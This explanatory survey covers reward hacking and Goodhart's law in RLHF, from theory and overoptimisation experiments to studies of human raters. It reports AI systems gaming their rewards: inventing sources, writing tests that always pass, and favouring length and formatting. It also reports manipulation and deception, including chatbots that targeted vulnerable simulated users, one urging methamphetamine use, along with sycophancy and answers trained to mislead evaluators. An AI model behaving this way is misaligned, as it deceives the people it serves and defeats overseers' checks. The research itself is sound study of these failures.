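The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on university audits: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". At least two processes fit that description, and they need different remedies.

Selecting answers with high scores tends to select those whose scoring errors happened to be favourable. Suppose each answer's score is its true value plus an unrelated random error, and the true value and the error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers that score 4 then have an average true value of only 2. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. Under these assumptions,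 high-scoring answers are worse on average than their scores suggest, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

The other process is gaming, in which the policy raises the score without making the answer better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that amplify surface traits, such as length or deference, which go with high scores but have no causal link to success at the task. In the comparisons, sources accompanied accurate answers, but inventing a source doesn't make an answer accurate.

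The arithmetic in the table is the same regardless of why the fabricated answer scored 3. If the score came from chance error in fitting the reward model, a second model trained on fresh comparisons would probably not repeat it, and averaging the two models' scores would help. But the second model will make the same mistake if raters generally reward citations they don't check. A policy that has learned to invent sources can also do so on any other question.

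*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in which selecting lucky errors is "regressional" and gaming of this sort is "causal". It also includes an "extremal" variant, where the proxy stops tracking quality at extreme values, and an "adversarial" one, where an agent deliberately exploits the gap between proxy and quality. The paper also cites a proof that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must put too little effort into any quality the measurements leave out.

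A score can rank a worse answer above a better one by a tiny margin. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives its own three-answer example, in which a rare answer with an acceptability of 0.4 scores 0.64 and one with an acceptability of 0.9 scores 0.62. A policy that maximises the score alone would always choose the worse answer. Under a KL penalty, the effect depends on the size of the gap relative to β. In this example, β would have to fall to about 0.03 before the worse answer's odds against the better one doubled.

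### When no policy can exploit a score

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine whether a developer could choose a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but impossible to exploit. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They prove that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same.

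This happens because expected reward is linear in each outcome's probability. With three possible answers, every policy is a point in a triangle. Policies with the same expected score lie on straight, parallel lines across it, as do policies with the same expected true value. Unless the two sets of lines run in the same direction, they cross at every point, and from any crossing some change in policy raises one quantity and lowers the other. In the South African example, moving one percentage point of probability from the correct answer to the fabricated one adds 0.02 to the expected score and subtracts 0.02 from the expected true value. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because small changes are still possible among them.

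For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies differ in behaviour, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot's choices are fixed in advance, it has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is then unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the robot can also act at random, the two-room proxy becomes hackable too. It gives 0.5 points for cleaning the attic half the time and 0 for always cleaning the kitchen, although the kitchen policy is worth twice as much to the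 owner.

The impossibility result applies to language models because a model assigns probabilities to its answers, and training can adjust those probabilities almost continuously. A developer choosing among twenty saved versions of a model is choosing from a finite set, but the theorem for finite sets doesn't show that the developer's own reward model is one of the unhackable ones.

The impossibility result also proves only that a harmful move exists, not that training will make it. The score in the South African example is hackable, yet every reduction in β down to about 1.34 improves the policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The definition even counts policies with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. For example, they doubt that an agent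 learning to wash dishes would solve climate change. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it, a check that a good reward-model score can't replace.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true value plus error and shows that whether the KL penalty can contain a reward model's mistakes depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed or light-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Incomes and stock-market returns are familiar examples. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

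If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy achieves an expected score as high as you like at a KL divergence from the starting policy as close to zero as you like. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of answers that score above a very high threshold t to c/t, for any chosen c. Those answers contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

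For instance, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for t above 1. An answer then has a one in a trillion chance of scoring over 10,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. If scores instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 12.

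Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model 999 times in 1,000. If true value is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is so small, so the whole gain in score comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that training does not improve true value. A similar result holds if an optimiser accepts any answer scoring above a threshold, so the problem is not limited to KL divergence.

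If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then expected true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail without independence. In one counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre answers have any error. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and raising the score threshold stops improving the answers selected. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results on this subject as a progression in which optimisation stays useful while the goal has the heavier tail, becomes useless as the error's tail grows heavier, and does harm in the worst cases.

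Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 16,000 chatbot-generated texts with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but would gain only less than 0.03 in expected score. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

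This particular failure therefore looks unlikely for an ordinary chatbot. Kwa and colleagues point out that the damaging policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training need not reach them. A developer can also prevent the failure by capping the reward, though a cap can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. But even with light tails, the KL penalty is not a sufficient safeguard. Controlled experiments find that true quality falls under heavy optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

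### What accuracy on ordinary answers guarantees

Developers normally judge a reward model by its accuracy on answers from the starting policy. In the South African example, the reward model is right on 99% of these answers and off by 4 points on the rest, for an average error of 0.04. Yet a policy that maximises this score without a penalty always gives the fabricated answer, worth −1, when an answer worth 1 was available. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, is 2, the largest it could be. If the fabricated answer had a starting probability of one in a million, the average error would drop to 0.000004 and the regret would still be 2.

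The KL penalty protects against rare errors, but the protection improves slowly as the errors get rarer. The fabricated answer becomes more likely than the correct one when β falls below 0.59 in the original example, and below 0.16 in the one-in-a-million version. Making the fabricated answer 10,000 times rarer lets the developer reduce β by less than a factor of four. A reward model's low error on the starting model's answers is therefore weak evidence that it will score a strongly optimised policy's answers accurately. The obvious remedy is to test the reward model again on that policy's answers.

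In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask what a developer can conclude from a proxy that is correlated with true reward on a base policy's behaviour. They call such a proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. It ignores proxies that were poor from the start, and it doesn't count a mediocre improvement in true reward as hacking. In the South African example, score and true value have a correlation of 0.69 at the start, but the score is hackable by this definition because maximising it gives a true value of −1, compared with 0.28 for the base policy.

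Their main theorem puts a floor under the change in true value. With ρ for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of each quantity on the base policy, it states:

gain in true value / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in score / σ_score − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1 over the new policy's answers. The proof splits the score into a part that follows true value and a remainder that averages to zero on the base policy. A new policy can increase the remainder by favouring unusual answers, which looks like real progress, but the square root limits the increase.

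The bound is informative in the South African example. At β = 2 it guarantees a gain of at least 0.056, and the actual gain is 0.074. At β = 1 it guarantees 0.063, and the actual gain is 0.068. At β = 0.5 it no longer guarantees a gain and allows a loss of up to 0.62; the policy loses 0.56. The guarantee disappears because χ² rises from 1.4 at β = 1 to 34 at β = 0.5. The KL divergence rises only from 0.3 to 2.2. At β = 0.5 the fabricated answer is 59 times as likely as it was originally, and the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio, about 4, while χ² depends on the ratio itself. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ² instead of KL.

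To use the guarantee, a developer has to know the correlation, which rare answers can strongly affect. A sample of 100 answers from the starting model has a 37% chance of containing no fabricated ones. Score and true value would then match perfectly in the sample, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. The theorem also covers only policies that stick to behaviour the base policy sometimes shows. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases showing that a positive guarantee may be unattainable even when some policy improves on both proxy and true reward.

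When a system acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can add up to very different situations. A penalty on changes in each action's probability, whether it uses KL, χ² or a similar measure, therefore can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step kept its action probabilities close to the base policy's but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The remedy is to penalise changes in how often the system reaches each situation. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

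Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the χ² penalty in practice, using a large reward model to stand in for true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on that model, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The policy scored 16.81 after training with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Using a well-chosen penalty therefore mattered far more in this test than whether it was KL or χ².

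### Better proxies and weaker optimisers

Later work tries to make the guarantee easier to obtain. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrects a proxy using feedback and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected proxy does at least as well as the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of proxies sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so that the policy can't depend on the quirks of one. This should help with flaws that differ from proxy to proxy, but if every plausible proxy favours citations because the raters do, the policy can still exploit that.

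*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises expected proxy reward does worse than one given no information about the goal, unless the goal is specified with an astronomical number of bits. The paper also proves a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. Under certain conditions, for any amount of information about the goal, however small, there is a proxy that improves on present performance as long as the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

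The pessimistic theorem applies to an agent that fully maximises its proxy, which a chatbot trained for a limited time under a KL penalty does not do. The theorem doesn't predict that any existing model will cause a catastrophe. The more immediate implication for developers is that a proxy's safety depends on the system optimising it. A reward model that worked well for one policy may fail with a more capable successor that can find high-scoring answers the earlier policy never reached.

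## Experiments that optimise against a score with a known standard

The mathematics explains why true quality can rise and then fall as a policy is optimised against an imperfect score, but we can't use it to locate the peak for an actual reward model. Finding the peak requires measuring the true quality of answers throughout training, and collecting that many human judgments would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. Their measurements come from GPT-3 models and are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use their experimental design.

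### A model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy while recording the gold score, which played no part in the optimisation.

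One method was best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The model doesn't change, but the selected answers differ from its usual ones by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs.

The table shows some of the answers that a small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

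| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score rises with n because a larger sample offers more to choose from. The gold score rises, falls and rises again. Scores on single questions are often this erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

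### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and let R be the average gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a measures how much the proxy helps and b measures how quickly it becomes misleading. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

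| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a² / 4b | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | a / b | e^(a/b) |

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. It falls back to its starting level at a KL divergence of 16, which would require choosing among about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

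Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, where they say it probably doesn't hold.

Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall, because with such error, higher scores would still mean better answers on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

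Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation under the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Adding a KL penalty made surprisingly little difference to the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found a large benefit from a well-chosen penalty, but the two results are compatible because Laidlaw and colleagues compared finished runs, and an unpenalised run can go well past its peak.

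*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on coding tasks, in which models could earn reward by defining a test function that always passes. Without a KL penalty, 49.8% of responses did this while giving a wrong solution, when tested under the system prompt for programmers. A heavier penalty suppressed the trick but also prevented most of the benefit of training, keeping accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

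### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were safer to optimise. In reinforcement learning, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while a stayed roughly constant. If a is 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.

The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence against the worry that a more capable policy will exploit a given reward model more severely. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model could deliberately manipulate its grader.

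More comparisons improved a proxy once it had about 2,000. With fewer, it barely beat guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and going over the same ones four times gave 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, plus a constant. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak. A plain logarithm did almost as well, while a straight line explained only 57%. The pattern held when they added realistic noise that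 reversed a third of the labels.

Their explanation treats training as picking the best answer from a set. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. A policy limited to a KL divergence of K can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information. The smaller of the two limits applies, so a developer should let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of M.

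Adding comparisons therefore brings steeply diminishing returns. If the fitted curve continued, it would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates KL-penalised training, so the formula still needs testing on policies trained by reinforcement learning and on human preferences.

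Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes may be a better use of raters' time. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model at each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gain is

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. This can't continue for ever, and they expected the formula to fail when the stages became very short.

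### How far a model can stand in for people

In the riddle, the gold model scored "a pothole" above the right answer, "a sponge", so a policy that learned to say "a pothole" would have improved by the experiment's standard.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their setup captures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The gold model learned from labellers, who can choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The proxies also shared the gold model's GPT-3 architecture, which may have made them agree with it more than they would with people. On the other hand, many of the proxies were much smaller than one a developer would use. The experiments are still good evidence that quality rises and then falls, but a developer can't use the fitted constants to predict when real users will start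 to find a chatbot worse.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, yet they produce the same rise and fall in quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and judged quality by GPT-4's preferences.

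Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation when trained with IPO. How accurately the policy's implicit scores predicted people's choices had little or no relation to the quality of the summaries, so a developer can't use that accuracy to spot the decline.

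Rafailov and colleagues explain the problem with a case of three possible answers. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss is lowest when training changes the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If A and B started out equally likely, a policy that gives each 50% minimises the loss, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to C and splits the rest equally between A and B. With real text, nearly all possible answers are unjudged, like C.

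### Length and formatting

Policies tend to exploit features that accompany good answers and are easy to produce. Length is the best-documented example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that longer answers accounted for much of the increase in reward during RLHF. Training with a reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, quality still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the fall worse. They also found that length explained more of the implicit score in smaller models and in models kept close to their starting point. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features.

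*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds markdown formatting, emojis and particular short phrases to the list. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* mentions confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens. Confidence might fool raters, but the tokens score well because of a quirk in the reward model that no rater would share.

Deliberately rewarding formatting can also make a model's answers worse. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. The model had learned to give short, neatly formatted wrong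 answers. Correct answers then became so rare in each group of samples that training could rarely reinforce them. Each reward measured what it was supposed to. Accuracy was judged against the problems' known answers, which are a firmer standard than a gold model's scores.

Detailed rubrics can fail in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without one preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete and included more of what the rubric asked for, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Stronger graders reduced reward hacking but couldn't penalise faults that the rubric didn't mention.

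### Ensembles and later fixes

An early remedy was to train several reward models and trust an answer's scores less when they differ. The policy's reward might be the lowest score, or the average score minus a penalty for differences between the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) showed that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation in the gold-model setup. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that policies still exploit features that every model in the ensemble rewards.

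*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead changed how a single reward model represents answers, compressing the representation so that it keeps what predicts people's choices and loses other details. The researchers reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among raters. The gold score eventually fell with a standard reward model but kept rising with the compressed one. In a separate comparison on real preference data, GPT-4 preferred the resulting chatbot's answers 54.5% of the time and a standard chatbot's 12% of the time, and the rest were ties. But compression can't remove a feature that predicts people's choices, as length often does.

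Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduce SignCert-PO, which changes the policy's updates but not the reward model. GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's average, so an error in the reward model does most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of that average. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move each answer to the other side. It gives less weight to answers that a small change would move, and reverses the update for those that move most easily.

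The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's answers to human-written ones.

| Training method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble of three reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
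| BSPO (a modified reward model) | 40.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 31.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training did badly, and little or not at all where ordinary training already worked. On the smallest model, even the peak gold score from ordinary training was lower than SignCert-PO's. The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on summaries and better on instructions, but each of its reward models was smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable.

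These gains may be hard to reproduce in practice. Ono and colleagues used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, which a developer without a gold standard can't do. SignCert-PO and ordinary training both failed when the KL penalty was very weak. The method also identifies scores that a small change would reverse, so it will miss mistakes the reward model makes with high confidence.

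Huang and colleagues keep adjusting the reward model as the policy changes, by giving it the policy's internal activations as input. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the win rate on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2–8.0%, but only by 2.9–6.1% after correcting for length. They update the reward model without new human labels, training it on pairs of answers that it already scores highest and lowest. If it already gives higher scores to answers with emojis, this training could strengthen that tendency.

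When rewards compete, Yuan and colleagues shift weight towards whichever is lagging. On three sets of mathematics problems, fixed weights had reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 56% to 38%, and shifting the weights raised it to 61%. With shifting weights, the model followed the required format less often, so its average across all three rewards was lower than with fixed weights. A developer choosing by that average alone would have picked the model that was worse at mathematics.

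### Training on simulated users' approval

The exploits described so far waste a reader's time or give wrong answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for more harmful ones in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained chatbots to win approval from users simulated by another language model, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking a trip. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned approval. One encouraged a simulated recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

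Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others. Mixing in safety training, or using a language model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

The researchers chose how many users would be susceptible and how they would respond, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many real people a chatbot could manipulate. The experiment does show that training can reinforce a harmful strategy even when it works on very few users. Such a strategy is easy to miss afterwards. If it affects 2% of conversations, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them.

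## Studies of the people who give the feedback

The experiments above used models in place of the people whose approval RLHF is meant to maximize. That approval is itself a proxy for other things, such as whether an answer is correct or helps the person who asked. Researchers can check how good a proxy it is by using tasks with known answers, or by finding out how people fare after acting on an answer they liked.

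### What disagreement between raters means

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is typical of such studies. Coin tosses would give 50%. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time on which of two answers was better, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a single answer was acceptable. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers screened 50 candidates with a set of easy comparisons and hired 16. Even these raters agreed only 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the type of task.

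An agreement rate of 73% can have different causes. Two raters who share the same standards will agree that often if each picks the worse answer by mistake 16% of the time. Raters will also agree on 73% of pairs if nobody makes mistakes but 16% of them always want the opposite of what the rest want, for example if they prefer brief answers and the rest prefer thorough ones. A developer could tell these cases apart by showing the same raters the same pairs again. Careless raters would repeat their earlier choice 73% of the time, while raters who disagree because of their values would always repeat it. Collecting more labels can correct careless mistakes, but it can't settle a difference in values.

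*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls these problems label noise and preference ambiguity. As an example of ambiguity, it gives a cautious answer, which people may want in a safety-critical setting but dislike in casual conversation. Two raters with the same values could disagree about such an answer because they imagine different settings.

Some labels may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of research showing that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so averaging would not cancel it out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of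 prompts. That is a large change in the training signal, but it doesn't show which verdicts were right, because consistent raters can also be wrong.

Raters' errors may also be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing whether working conditions change what raters notice and reward, and warns that shared conditions could cause many raters to make the same errors. By the standard formula, n raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. At a correlation of 0.3, 11 raters are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

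### Errors in confident answers

Raters can agree with one another and all miss the same error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for such errors by comparing two groups of crowdworkers. One group rated 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The other group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. A refusal to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misreporting of the source material lowered it much less. Raters also agreed least about factual errors, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals, which anyone can spot without looking anything up.

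As an attention check, the researchers included some answers to the wrong question. Raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time, so they were evidently reading the answers. An answer to the wrong question is no less likely to be true, but raters also marked these answers as containing more factual errors, apparently because a bad first impression affected their other judgments.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. They then checked 300 texts for each type of error and compared their counts with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers reported more in the cautious texts.

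A model trained on such ratings could score higher by sounding more certain without being more accurate. There is less evidence that this happens in practice. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but good answers may also tend to sound assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but it differed from them in other ways too. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they counted errors, so their counts are not a fully independent standard.

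### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether raters favour answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant, and used GPT-4 to assess how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model using only these features correctly predicted human choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

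No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify even an effect this small. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. If two answers are otherwise equal, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the favoured one by exp(0.24 / β), which is 1.6 when β is 0.5 and 11 when β is 0.1.

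Sharma and colleagues got less clear-cut results when they optimised against a real reward model. As reinforcement learning progressed, Anthropic's Claude 2 slanted its feedback more towards what users said they liked and repeated their mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences can't be the only cause.

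Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Versions that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. This suggests that the behavior comes from later training, though not necessarily from learning from preferences, because later training also includes imitating example answers.

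Sharma and colleagues also tested raters, using 266 common misconceptions. For each, they paired a reply that explained why the user was wrong with one that agreed with the user. To make the agreement persuasive, they generated 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's false belief, and a person who held that belief would probably choose the agreeing reply more often.

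The reward model for Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. The researchers then used it to choose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. About 75% of the replies it chose for the hardest misconceptions still agreed with the user, compared with about 25% for an ideal grader that always preferred truthful replies.

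### Approval that rises without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make a model's errors more convincing to real people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could measure correctness and approval separately.

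The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Each group judged answers written before and after training to 250 questions, without knowing which model had written them.

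| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last row includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so better answers can't explain the increase in approval. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters judged its answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

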